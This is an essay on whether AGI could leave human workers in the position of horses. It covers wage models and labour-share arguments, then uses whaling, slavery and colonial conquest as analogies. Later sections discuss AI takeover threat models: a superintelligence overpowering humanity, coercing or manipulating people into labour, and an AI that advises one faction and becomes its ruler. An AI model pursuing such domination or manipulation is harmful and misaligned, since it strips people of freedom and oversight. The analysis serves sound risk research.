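In the old agricultural economy, if wages fell below subsistence, workers died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. AGIs would remove this grim safeguard because they could keep working at a wage on which a person would starve, as long as it covered their electricity. If they made better use of land than farms did, they could also bid up the price of land and therefore of food.

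Barnett guesses that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100 years. These guesses already allow for some of Tabarrok's considerations, including regulation and customers who prefer human workers. The two disagree less about the next few decades than their articles' titles suggest. Tabarrok relies on technology and investment staying ahead of the growing number of AIs, which Barnett also finds plausible for a while. Tabarrok has no answer to the argument about physical limits, but that argument concerns a time that may be very far off.

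Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that once computers can do all valuable work, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to do a worker's job, which is what that computing power could earn elsewhere. An employer has no reason to pay a person more than that. The tractor capped the value of a horse in much the same way. But if computing power is scarce and has very lucrative uses, a person whose work saves some of it could still be paid well.

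The argument so far concerns only wages, but people can also live on other income. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect wages to collapse while living standards rise sharply, since people also get income from investments. That outcome depends on investors keeping what they own and on somebody providing for people who have no investments.

### A model of people working alongside machines

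If people can use better tools, why wouldn't better tools keep their wages up? The author of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* sketched an answer in reply to a reader. Suppose there are two ways to produce the same goods, one using people with equipment and one using equipment alone:

Y = A_h L^a K_h^(1−a) + A_r K_r

The first part is what L workers produce with equipment K_h, and A_h measures how good the technology for people is. The second part is what robots and computers K_r produce without people, and A_r measures how good those machines are.

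An investor can put money into either kind of equipment and will choose whichever earns more. Investors therefore move money until an extra unit of equipment earns the same in both places. At that point, equipment per worker is proportional to (A_h/A_r)^(1/a). As robots improve relative to the technology for people, investors take equipment away from human workers, or at least stop replacing it. The wage is then proportional to A_h × (A_h/A_r)^((1−a)/a), and it grows each year at a rate of

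(growth of A_h − (1−a) × growth of A_r) ÷ a

Wages hold steady only if the technology for people improves at 1−a times the rate of the robots. If a is two-thirds, its usual value, and robots improve by 10 percent a year, the technology for people must improve by 3.3 percent a year to keep wages steady. If it improves by only 1.5 percent, wages fall by about 2.75 percent a year.

| Growth of A_h per year | Growth of A_r per year | Change in wage per year | Wage after 25 years (start = 100) |
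|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | −3.5% | 42 |
| 1.5% | 10% | −2.75% | 50 |
| 3.3% | 10% | 0 | 100 |
| 4% | 10% | +1% | 128 |

The model accounts for Tabarrok's point that people can use technology, and shows how that ability could fail to protect them. People in the model are free to use tools, and their tools improve every year. They lose because somebody has to buy the tools, and the same money earns more in a factory without workers. In the row with 1.5 percent growth, equipment per worker shrinks by almost 13 percent a year.

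The result is sensitive to numbers nobody knows. Technology for people that improved by 4 percent a year would be enough to raise wages, and some of the research that improves robots would presumably help people too. The author thinks deliberate policy could shift the balance towards technology for people. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds a similar race in a more complex model, where the set of tasks that still require people shrinks towards nothing. If that set halves, the boost AI gives people in the remaining tasks has to double to keep total labour income level, all else being equal.

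### Where the saved money goes

In the toy model, both methods make the same goods, and buyers don't care which method a seller used. Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, objects to models of this kind. Albrecht argues that when AI makes something cheaper, customers spend the savings on something else, and what happens to workers depends on whether that other purchase involves human work.

Albrecht borrows his method from Leontief's work on how industries buy from one another, in which any purchase can be traced back through its supply chain. Buying a cup of coffee pays the barista, the roaster, the lorry driver, the farmer and whoever built the lorry. Albrecht calls the total labour along the chain *embodied labour* and takes "humans become horses" to mean that embodied labour falls to zero in everything anyone buys.

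So far, spending has tended to shift towards human work. Most American consumer spending went on physical goods in 1929, but about two-thirds now goes on services, which pay more of their revenue to workers. The industries that buy the most software pay workers 67 percent of the value they add, against 55 percent in those that buy the least. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because an industry may buy a lot of software simply because it employs a lot of people who work at computers. Albrecht also cites a pattern in early textiles, steel and cars. Power looms cut the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, but cloth became so cheap that employment in textiles rose for decades. It fell only when people had about as much cloth as they wanted. The use of horses followed the same pattern, rising for decades after railways arrived and then falling.

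Albrecht then puts a lower bound on labour's share of income. He supposes that AI takes over 85 percent of the economy entirely, and that human labour makes up at least 30 percent of the other 15 percent, which consists of things like elder care, surgery, live performance and skilled trades. Labour's share is then at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 percent. He grants that this is not large, but it isn't zero, and the economy may be much bigger by then.

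Labour now gets around 60 percent of income. If its share fell to 4.5 percent, output would have to grow about thirteenfold (60 ÷ 4.5) for workers as a group to earn as much as they do now. That would take almost 90 years at 3 percent annual growth, or about 27 years at 10 percent. If the share fell to 4.5 percent sooner, total labour income would drop. Even if total labour income held up, most of it might go to a small number of surgeons and performers. The 4.5 percent bound depends on two figures that Albrecht assumes. If only 5 percent of spending stayed with human work, the same calculation would give 1.5 percent.

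Zero is also an odd standard for a comparison with horses, because their numbers never fell to zero either. The number of horses on American farms fell by about 89 percent, and if labour's share went from 60 percent to 4.5 percent, it would fall by more than 92 percent. Growth in the total pulling power used on farms did not make up for the horses' shrinking share of it. Their share dropped so far between 1920 and 1960 that total power would have had to grow about twenty-sevenfold to keep their combined contribution level, and it grew less than fourfold. Albrecht makes a good case that human work will not vanish, but his bound does not rule out an outcome as bad as the one horses had.

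### Whether people will keep paying for people

The size of that human remainder depends on how much people want things because a person made them. Philip Trammell calls such things human-intrinsic goods. A concert is one example, if part of what the audience wants is a human performer. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he first shows that even a mild taste for them could in principle give workers nearly all of the economy's income. He supposes that a person's satisfaction is

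u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-made ones. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made goods only one. But machines can multiply and people can't, and each extra machine-made good is worth less than the last. Prices follow what one more unit is worth to the buyer. With L fixed at 1, labour gets about 9 percent of spending when K is 1, about half when K is 5, and nearly 99 percent when K is 10. By then everyone has so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing.

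Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, because machines would invent new goods as well as make more of the old ones, and people who are tired of the old goods may want the new ones very much. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, because other firms kept inventing drinks. Its share fell even though the company could limit its supply and many people are attached to it. Trammell also imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who reasons that people will eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and will spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, people are vastly richer, but the share they spend on singers is still close to zero because they can now buy cars and smartphones.

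His other main argument is that watching a human performance takes an evening, and people give up more by using it that way as machine-made entertainment improves. They might turn down the human version even if it were free, just as few would go back to travelling by slow, bumpy horse if offered one for free. People would also want to spend their money on other things, including beachfront land, weapons, lawsuits and extra years of life. Trammell concludes that labour's share probably falls towards zero in the long run. Wages themselves might still rise, though he thinks they too could fall to zero.

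Imas, Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind and a professor at the University of Chicago, is more hopeful. In *What will be scarce?*, he expects workers to move into a "relational sector" of nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers, hospitality staff and craftspeople, where the human is part of what the customer is buying. These fields already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He notes that Starbucks automated much of its coffee-making, then reversed course and hired more baristas after finding that customers liked the hospitality.

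Imas has two kinds of evidence. First, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri studied how economies moved from farming to factories to services. They attribute over 75 percent of the shift to people wanting different things as they got richer, and only about a quarter to changes in price. Rich people today also spend relatively more on labour-intensive services. The second is an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print but 21 percent to that of an AI-generated one. This is decent evidence that people value human origin in art, but it can't show how much of their income they would spend on it once they had everything else, or whether the same holds for childcare.

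Trammell replied in the comments that comparing rich and poor people at one moment is misleading, because both choose from the same range of goods. Since the Dark Ages, the rich have probably spent more on human performers than the poor have, and the world has become hundreds of times richer, but the share of spending on performers has hardly changed because people spent the money on new inventions instead. Imas's broader list of jobs partly answers this objection, since nursing and teaching have grown a great deal. But they grew while no machine could do them, so we can't tell from their growth how much people would pay for a human nurse if a machine were just as good.

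Imas and Trammell are also answering different questions. Imas allows that labour's share may fall and claims only that it will remain substantial, while Trammell asks about the limit as machines keep multiplying. Their predictions for the next few decades could both come true.

On Patel's podcast, Imas said that a horse was only an input, so buyers lost nothing if an engine gave them the same result. His view holds only if "a human is not a horse" in this respect, and he said economists lack the data to know in how many jobs that is true. Horses were not only an input, since racing and pony rides require an actual horse, but this relational sector was much smaller than the sectors where engines replaced them.

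The relational sector also depended entirely on human customers. Patel pointed out that machines trading with each other will not want a human barista. Imas said he saw no reason to think that AIs with their own welfare and the ability to make their own decisions would prefer to deal with humans. So the sector could support people only to the extent that humans still had money to spend.

### What has happened to work so far

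The *Remote Labor Index*, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, comes fairly close to measuring how well AI substitutes for paid workers. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to video animation, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work. An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish, and judges decide whether a client would accept the result as at least equal to a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had succeeded on 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for that model's successor, Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

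That is a rise of more than sixteenfold in about thirteen months. But freelance projects are self-contained, unlike most jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Similarly, the tractor of 1915 could already plough a whole field but could not run a farm.

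Employment has changed much less than the index. In January 2026, two Goldman Sachs analysts considered Leontief's question about horses, and Edwards (2026) summarized their level of concern as "Quite, but not too much". In June, Imas said about the American data that "you really have to squint to see anything happening".

The clearest signs that human workers are in the horse's position, though limited, involve young people. Brynjolfsson, who had compared people with horses in 2015, found with Chandar and Chen in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed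 occupations since late 2022, with no visible fall in total headcount.

Horse breeders produced fewer colts long before most farmers gave up the horses they had. An employer that keeps its staff but stops hiring graduates is doing something similar.

Youth hiring may be falling for reasons other than AI, though. Statistics Canada found that it had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). A Brookings review cites Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better. Horse breeders in 1920 could see that tractors were the problem, but studies have not yet established whether employers who hire fewer graduates in 2026 are reacting to AI, to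 the cost of borrowing or to both.

### Trade with a party that can take

Every argument so far assumes that employers have to pay for the work they want. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* traces this assumption to Ricardo's example. Without trade, England needs 220 hours of work to make one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs 170. If each specialises in the product where it has a comparative advantage, together they can make the same amounts in less time. Both gain because either could refuse a bad offer and keep making its own cloth and wine.

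The post then imagines that England's ruler conquers Portugal and orders its people to make whatever he wants. He would still assign the work efficiently, with each country doing what it is relatively best at. But the Portuguese could no longer refuse to trade and support themselves instead, and whether they gained would depend on what he wanted for them. Horses were always in this position. They never agreed to trade with their owners and could not leave, so Ricardo's theory never implied that they would gain.

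A superintelligence able to overpower humanity might put humans in the horse's position. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the post quotes, adds that people's labour may be worth less to the stronger party than the land they live on, or than the sunlight that falls on it. The wage models can't rule this out, because in them anyone who wants land or machines has to buy or rent them from their owners. The models could at most help such an AI work out whether human labour was worth more than the workers' upkeep. If it was, the AI would have a reason to keep people working but not to pay them.

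## Whales, enslaved workers and the fuels said to have spared them

An AI with power over people would have a reason to make them work only if their work was worth more than their upkeep, and Van Belle expects that it would not be. In an appendix on the worst things a sentient superintelligence might do to humanity, Van Belle considers slavery unlikely because robots would be cheaper and more reliable at physical work and the AI would have no use for forced human thinking. Van Belle also doubts that the AI would kill people for resources, since it would mostly want computing equipment and energy and could get both elsewhere, perhaps more easily in outer space.

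Simple arithmetic supports Van Belle on labour and energy. A fit labourer can sustain about 75 watts over an eight-hour day, which amounts to 0.6 kilowatt-hours of useful work. An American household pays roughly ten cents for that much electricity, far less than the cost of a day's food. Using people as a source of energy, as the machines do in the film *The Matrix*, would be worse still. Someone who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day gives off an average of about 116 watts, nearly all of it as heat, so the machines would do better to burn the food.

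Van Belle's conclusion also relies on the general claim that the strong leave the weak alone once they have a better source of whatever they were taking. The usual example is the whale, which petroleum is said to have saved, but whalers killed far more whales in the twentieth century than they had when people burned whale oil in lamps. In 1861, two years after the Pennsylvania oil strike, the magazine *Vanity Fair* printed a cartoon of whales holding a grand ball to celebrate it. Messinger and Trembath, in *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice*, cite the historian Louis Stotz, who wrote in 1938 that the discovery had given "life to the few remaining whales".

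### The trade in lamp oil

Whale oil burned more brightly and with less smoke than most other fuels. By the 1740s it lit more than 5,000 street lamps in London, according to Chemistry World's *When we ate whales for breakfast*. The finest oil, from the head of the sperm whale, was expensive, so it went mainly to lighthouses, city lamps and wealthy homes. Factories also used whale oil to lubricate machines. *In Retrospect* (Davis, Gallman and Gleiter, 1997), the last chapter of an economic history of American whaling, puts the industry's output in 1860 at almost $8 million, more than that of 583 of the country's 631 manufacturing industries.

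Other fuels were competing with whale oil well before 1859. Messinger and Trembath, writing for the Breakthrough Institute, a research centre that favours technological solutions to environmental problems, describe several. Households burned lard oil, tallow candles and camphene, a lamp fuel made from turpentine. Towns piped in gas made from coal, and by the 1850s the American market for it was about a quarter the size of the market for whale and fish oil. The tariff on British coal fell by 75 percent in 1846, and Messinger and Trembath think the drop in the whale catch at about the same time was no coincidence. The first kerosene, in the 1850s, was also made from coal, before petroleum made it abundant.

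American output of sperm oil fell from 4.6 million gallons a year in the late 1830s to 2.6 million in the late 1850s. If the main cause had been customers switching to gas and lard, the price should have fallen too, but adjusted for inflation it rose from $0.93 to $1.39 a gallon. The decline was therefore mostly a supply problem. Lewis (2026), in *Whale Oil*, blames overhunting. Davis and colleagues found no serious shortage of whales and put more weight on wages, because businesses ashore were hiring away many of the best crewmen.

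The pattern changed after 1860, with output falling another 79 percent and the price falling 54 percent by the early 1900s, as one would expect if customers had switched from whale oil to kerosene. So petroleum did reduce the killing of whales, but it did so by speeding up a decline that had begun about twenty years earlier.

Some whalers kept hunting after the lamp trade collapsed because they could still sell whalebone, the springy plates that some whales use to filter food from the sea. Whalebone was used to stiffen corsets, so kerosene could not replace it. Its price rose almost fifteenfold between 1854 and 1904, and Davis and colleagues estimate that whalebone alone kept the American industry going for at least fifteen more years.

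### Steamships and margarine

In the 1860s, while American whaling shrank, the Norwegian Svend Foyn was working out how to hunt whales with engines. His first catcher was almost ninety-five feet long, with a steam engine and seven whale guns, whereas American whalers rowed up to a whale in a wooden boat less than thirty feet long. In 1872 he patented a harpoon that carried a grenade. He could now catch blue whales, fin whales and their relatives, which had been too fast for sailing crews. Foyn also sold nearly the whole animal. Sailing crews took the blubber, which holds only 40 to 50 percent of a whale's oil, but Foyn's factories on shore also boiled oil out of the rest and turned the remains into fertiliser, cattle feed, tinned meat and glue.

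Whaling is profitable when a whale sells for more than it costs to catch. Suppose the products of one whale sell for $1,000 and catching it costs $800. If kerosene halves the price to $500, whalers stop hunting. If engines then cut the cost of a catch to $300, they resume, even at the lower price. These numbers are invented, but fossil fuels did lower both the price of whale products and the cost of catching whales.

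The value of a whale then recovered as well. *Advances in Oil Technology*, a chapter in a history of British whaling, dates the recovery to a world shortage of fat in 1906. Makers of soap and margarine were competing for scarce animal fat, and chemists learned to solidify liquid whale oil by adding hydrogen. Output of whale oil almost tripled in four years, from 47,387 tons in 1909–10 to 134,000 tons in 1913–14. An article on the environmental website Resilience reports that whale oil made up 37 percent of British margarine in the mid-1930s, and that in 1938 the British government classed it with meat and sugar as essential to national defence.

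By then whalers were using factory ships, which ran on fossil fuel and could process a catch far from shore. In 1938 one observer estimated that a single factory ship could take more whales in a season than the American fleet of 1846, which had more than 700 vessels.

Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko made the first full count of the industrial catch in *Emptying the oceans* (2014). They estimate that whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales between 1900 and 1999, about 2 million of them in the Southern Hemisphere. When one species grew scarce, the fleets moved on to another. In *Why Oil Didn't Save the Whales* (Resilience, 2020), the smallholder and writer Chris Smaje puts the blue whale catch in the 1930–31 season alone at nearly 30,000. The blue whale population eventually fell from about 340,000 to 5,000, according to Our World in Data's *Global whaling peaked in the 1960s* (2022).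 Smaje thinks whalers turned back to the sperm whale in the 1950s partly because so few blue whales remained.

The sperm whale is the best test of the claim that petroleum spared whales, because its oil was the finest lamp fuel. Resilience gives rough totals for three periods, from which yearly averages can be calculated.

| Period | Sperm whales killed | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1712–1899 | About 300,000 | 1,600 |
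| 1900 to mid-1962 | About 300,000 | 4,800 |
| Mid-1962 to 1972 | About 300,000 | 30,000 |

The worst decade for sperm whales thus began a century after kerosene came into use. Whitehead and Shin (2022), in *Current global population size, post-whaling trend and historical trajectory of sperm whales*, estimate, with wide margins of error, that there were about 1.95 million sperm whales before whaling and 845,000 in 2022. They also think whaling kept harming the species after it ended, because it had broken up groups of females and removed so many of the large males.

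Some of this killing served hardly any purpose. Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales over the century and hid a third of them from the International Whaling Commission, which was supposed to regulate the hunt. For example, the Soviet Union reported taking 11 right whales in the North Pacific but actually took 762, according to NOAA Fisheries' *First Estimate of Number of Whales Killed During Industrial Whaling 1900-1999* (2015). A scientist quoted by Resilience said the fleets killed humpbacks around Australia and New Zealand "for little reason other than to say they had killed them". The fleets had targets to meet under five-year plans, so a substitute for whale oil could not have protected these whales.

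Japanese whaling companies expanded into the Antarctic in the 1930s partly to sell oil to Europe. *Whaling as an interim oil supply industry* finds that they turned to using their ships to supply Antarctic meat only after the oil trade became unprofitable. A company that already has a fleet and crews has a reason to look for new customers when it loses its main one.

### Whether substitutes or laws ended whaling

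In *Why Petroleum Did Not Save the Whales* (2017), the sociologist York argues that fossil fuels made industrial whaling possible and that whales survived only because governments restricted the hunt. York explains, "Technologies are typically deployed to increase profits, not to conserve resources". Ed Conway, the economics editor of Sky News, takes a similar view in *Kerosene did not save the sperm whale* (2024).

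In their reply to Conway, Messinger and Trembath agree that petroleum led to industrial whaling and to a peak catch about three times as high as the nineteenth century's. But they still say that fossil fuels saved the whales, first in the nineteenth century by replacing whale oil in lamps, and again in the 1970s, when oil companies developed synthetic replacements for the remaining uses.

The second rescue is the more interesting claim, because it concerns which came first, the replacements or the bans. By the 1960s sperm oil had a valuable niche in lubricants for engines and gears under extreme pressure. Messinger and Trembath set out the sequence as follows:

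1. A chemist at Gulf Oil obtained patents in 1939 that covered synthetic oils with a structure similar to sperm oil.
2. Governments founded the International Whaling Commission in 1946, but catches went on rising for two decades.
3. At a meeting of the lubricant industry in 1971, two speakers reported that replacements now matched sperm oil on performance and price. One of them added that factories were already using most of them.
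4. The United States passed the Marine Mammal Protection Act in 1972.
5. The Whaling Commission voted in 1982 for a worldwide ban on commercial whaling, which took effect in 1986.

They conclude that the political will to protect whales depended on people expecting to manage without them. Conway says the bans came first and created a shortage. In his account, manufacturers then had to look for substitutes, and spending on research into synthetic esters rose sharply in the 1970s.

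Neither order fits all the evidence. Another participant in the 1971 meeting warned that few of the replacements would do everything sperm oil could, and this proved correct. General Motors had used whale oil in its automatic transmission fluid to prevent rust. When the company had to change the formula for its 1973 models, fittings in the cooling unit corroded and damaged the cars, according to War on the Rocks. Science News' *50 years ago, scientists thought a desert shrub might help save endangered whales* cites a 1975 report that the only substitute was an expensive palm wax from Brazil, though oil from the jojoba shrub looked promising. Messinger and Trembath themselves say that jojoba caught on commercially only in the late 1980s.

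By 1972 manufacturers could apparently replace sperm oil in many products but not all, and the law seems to have made the remaining users switch before they were ready. This is compatible with Messinger and Trembath's main idea, since Congress might well have hesitated if every factory in the country had still depended on whales. But there was still something for the law to ban, so cheap replacements did not end the hunt by themselves.

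Our World in Data attributes the decline of whaling to scarcity and the international ban as well as cheaper substitutes. Hunting became less profitable as whales became harder to find. The world catch peaked in the 1960s, at 703,000 whales for the decade, before any of the bans.

Many people had also come to care about whales for reasons unrelated to finding a better lubricant. Lewis describes an album of humpback songs that became a bestseller in 1970, a 1972 United Nations conference that called for a ten-year halt to whaling, and Greenpeace activists who put their boats between Soviet harpoons and the whales in 1975.

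The two sides also mean different things by "saved". Kerosene spared individual whales by reducing the number killed for some decades. But Davis and colleagues found that American whalers had not seriously depleted the stock of sperm whales, so the species was probably not in danger in 1859. By the time blue whales were in danger, people had been using kerosene for generations. York and Conway make the stronger case about petroleum in general, but Messinger and Trembath are right that a ban is easier to pass and enforce when obeying it costs little.

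### What a whale could have predicted

A short fable for people interested in AI risk presents the debate from the whales' side, with "AI" standing for Ape Intelligence. A whale named Whaliezer Seacowsky, after Eliezer Yudkowsky, warns a lecture audience that apes are quickly getting cleverer and could soon surpass whales. A sceptic replies that apes have no reason to hate whales, live on land and can barely dive. Seacowsky answers that apes need not hate anybody, because whales are made of blubber, which apes might want for uses such as food or making light. The mention of light persuades no one, and one listener wonders whether apes will grow a glowing organ and why that would be dangerous.

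The listener in the fable is being sensible, since nothing in a whale's experience connects its fat with light. The real history is a better example than the fable because humans could not predict the uses either. The cartoonist of 1861 understood lamps and had good reason to think the lamp trade was finished, but he could not have known that whale oil would later be used in hydrogenated margarine and automatic transmissions.

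One reader objected that the fable picks its example in hindsight. Bacteria could have worried that apes would evolve to destroy them, or humans that dogs would, and both would have been wrong. The objection is fair if someone uses the fable as evidence of how often a cleverer species destroys another, and hindsight is a similar problem for most historical forecasts about AI. It is less of a problem for the narrower lesson that the weaker party may be unable to list what the stronger one will want, because that lesson needs only one good example and whaling provides several.

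The same reader argued that whales able to hold such a debate would have had a very different history, because they could have traded with humans or threatened them. The reader added that humans treat obviously sentient beings differently, and would regard hunting talking whales for lamp oil much as they now regard hunting people for slaves. Another reader replied that whales may already be about as clever as humans and have a language that nobody has deciphered.

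Whales' intelligence has not helped them much, presumably because humans cannot understand their language, if they have one. People can already talk to AI systems, so humans would not have that problem. But the comparison with slavery is less comforting than the first reader intended. Enslaved people could speak, reason and plead with their owners in a shared language, yet most governments took centuries to outlaw slavery.

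### Cotton, steam and slavery

The American cotton gin is the best-known case against the claim, sometimes made, that engines made slavery unnecessary, much as kerosene supposedly made whaling unnecessary. Before Eli Whitney patented his version in 1794, a worker needed about a day to pick the seeds out of one pound of the short-fibred cotton that grows across most of the South. With a gin, one worker could clean about fifty pounds in a day.

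The cotton gin saved labour only in cleaning the cotton. Planters still needed people to plant, hoe and pick it, and cheap cleaning made cotton profitable to grow in places where it had not been before. The number of people enslaved in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Owners and traders forcibly moved roughly a million of them from the older states to the cotton country further south and west. Births account for much of the growth in the enslaved population, but the gin is a large part of why slavery stayed so profitable.

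Steam had a similar effect. Mills in northern England used steam engines to spin slave-grown cotton, and the faster they spun, the more cotton they bought. Cuban planters installed steam engines in their sugar mills and kept importing enslaved Africans into the 1860s. A machine that could replace cotton pickers did not go on sale until the 1940s, some eighty years after the end of American slavery. Slavery there had ended through a war, while enslaved workers were still worth a great deal to their owners.

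Historians have argued for decades about whether British slavery ended because it had become unprofitable. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that it did. In his account, the sugar islands were in decline, and British industrialists no longer wanted to protect them from competition. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the decline came after abolition and largely because of it. When Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, the trade was still profitable and the slave colonies were still growing in value to Britain. Drescher attributed abolition to politics and moral conviction, and pointed to the huge petitions that ordinary people signed.

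Many later historians accept Drescher's case that the slave economy was thriving in 1807, though they still dispute how much economic interests shaped the politics. When Parliament abolished slavery itself in 1833, it paid the owners £20 million in compensation. That suggests they were giving up something valuable, although they would no doubt have asked for money even if they weren't.

Williams comes closer to supporting the hopeful argument about AI, since he argued that exploitation ended when powerful people no longer gained from it. But even he did not say that a cheaper machine had freed anyone. If Drescher is right, enslaved people in the British colonies gained their freedom while their labour was still profitable, because enough people with power, or with influence over it, thought slavery was wrong. Enslaved people also helped end slavery by rebelling, most successfully in Haiti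 and again in Jamaica shortly before the 1833 Act. Forced labour still exists despite cheap engines, and the International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were subjected to it in 2021.

### What cheap robots would change

Writers on AI have hardly used this history. Van Belle's argument about slavery is a few sentences long and rests on the cost of robots, not on a historical case. The dispute over whales is about energy policy. The New Republic quotes York's complaint that people now expect renewable energy to suppress fossil fuels, just as some once expected fossil fuels to suppress whaling, and Lewis draws lessons for nuclear power. The fable is about AI, but it is a joke a few paragraphs long. What follows therefore applies the history to AI in a way nobody has tested.

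Van Belle's claim is in one respect safer than the claim about whales. The cotton gin left the picking to be done by hand, whereas a superintelligence with enough good robots would leave no such work for people. But the argument applies only once robots are plentiful. An AI might be superhuman at thinking well before then, and human labor would be the scarce input, as pickers were after 1794. If such an AI wanted to build quickly and did not care about people, it could have a strong reason to make them work.

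New technology can also make it cheaper to use people, as steam and Foyn's harpoon made it cheaper to catch whales. Van Belle argues against expecting slavery because a superintelligence that did want something from humans would have "cleverer or subtler ways" of getting it, including drugs, manipulation, brainwashing and re-education. The comparison with whaling makes these methods less reassuring. Forced labour has always been expensive to organise because captives run away, work badly and revolt. An AI that could get people to cooperate at almost no cost could find it worthwhile to use them for things that would never have justified the expense of guards.

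It is hard to say what an AI might want from people. Van Belle remarks that some people value sperm whales for ambergris, a substance from the whale's gut that perfumers still use. An AI might want people as experimental subjects, or for some purpose we could understand no better than a whale could understand perfume or margarine.

Being replaced is also riskier for enslaved workers than for whales, because the workers, like horses, are useful only while they are alive. When a machine can do their work more cheaply, the owner no longer has a reason to hold them or to feed them. That frees people who can support themselves, unless the owner wants their land.

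Whales also had the advantage of living in the sea, where few humans wanted to build anything. In response to the worry that a superintelligence would want the land people live on, Van Belle points out that even selfish humans set aside large areas for conservation, and that keeping people happy would take almost none of a superintelligence's resources. But it would still need a reason to use them that way. People created nature reserves and voted to stop whaling because some of them wanted the animals to survive.

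This part of Messinger and Trembath's argument is the most useful for thinking about AI. Many people already cared about whales, and synthetic oil made it cheap to act on that concern. Cheap robots could likewise make it easy for an AI that cared even slightly about humans to leave them free. An AI with no such concern would have one less reason to enslave people, but still no reason to protect them.

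## Conquest and colonial rule

Unlike horses and whales, the Aztecs, the Incas and the Aboriginal peoples of Australia could bargain with the people who had power over them. They were as human as the Europeans who landed on their coasts, interpreters soon appeared, and each side had things the other wanted. Colonial history shows that the ability to talk and trade is not enough to secure decent treatment from a stronger party.

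Writers on AI have mostly used conquest to argue about whether a newcomer with few resources could take power. That debate is also relevant to how an AI might treat humans, because conquerors who needed local help had to consider what their helpers wanted.

### Three conquests by small forces

The best-known comparison comes from *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. He argued against the view that an AI starting in one laboratory with little money would need godlike technology to defeat everyone else.

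Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, and over 200,000 lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. On his way inland, Cortés fought some peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. By his own account, he took the emperor hostage in the capital and ruled through him. The expedition was illegal, and a Spanish governor sent a force twice its size to arrest Cortés, but he defeated it and absorbed the survivors. The people of the capital then rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out in the summer of 1520 with heavy losses. They recovered in Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had never conquered. By May 1521 Cortés had returned with about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous allies, and the city fell that August.

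Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, who had just defeated his brother in a civil war, agreed to a meeting, where Pizarro ambushed and captured him. Pizarro gave orders through him for months, killed him, and then ruled through a puppet, Manco Inca. Manco escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards controlled the whole region by 1572. Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand men. In several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

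Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region even if it knows little about the place, quarrels internally and has only slightly better technology and cunning. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment could have taken Mexico, and he thinks the difference was the Spaniards' experience of meeting and subduing other peoples. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés, whereas the Incas had no idea what had happened to the Aztecs. An AI might have a similar advantage from better software for drones, military intelligence and persuasion. It might also start as an adviser to one human faction and become the real ruler.

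### What historians dispute

Many historians would not accept the puzzle that Kokotajlo set out to solve. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, calls it misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated massive empires, since the armies that won were mostly Indigenous. By Kokotajlo's own figures, at most about one in eighty of the attackers at Tenochtitlan was Spanish. Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that Indigenous people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. Not Even Past, a history website, reports that a later book by Restall describes the final siege as a war among noble factions of the Nahua, the people who included both the Aztecs and the Tlaxcalans. In this account, Cortés did not control the campaign.

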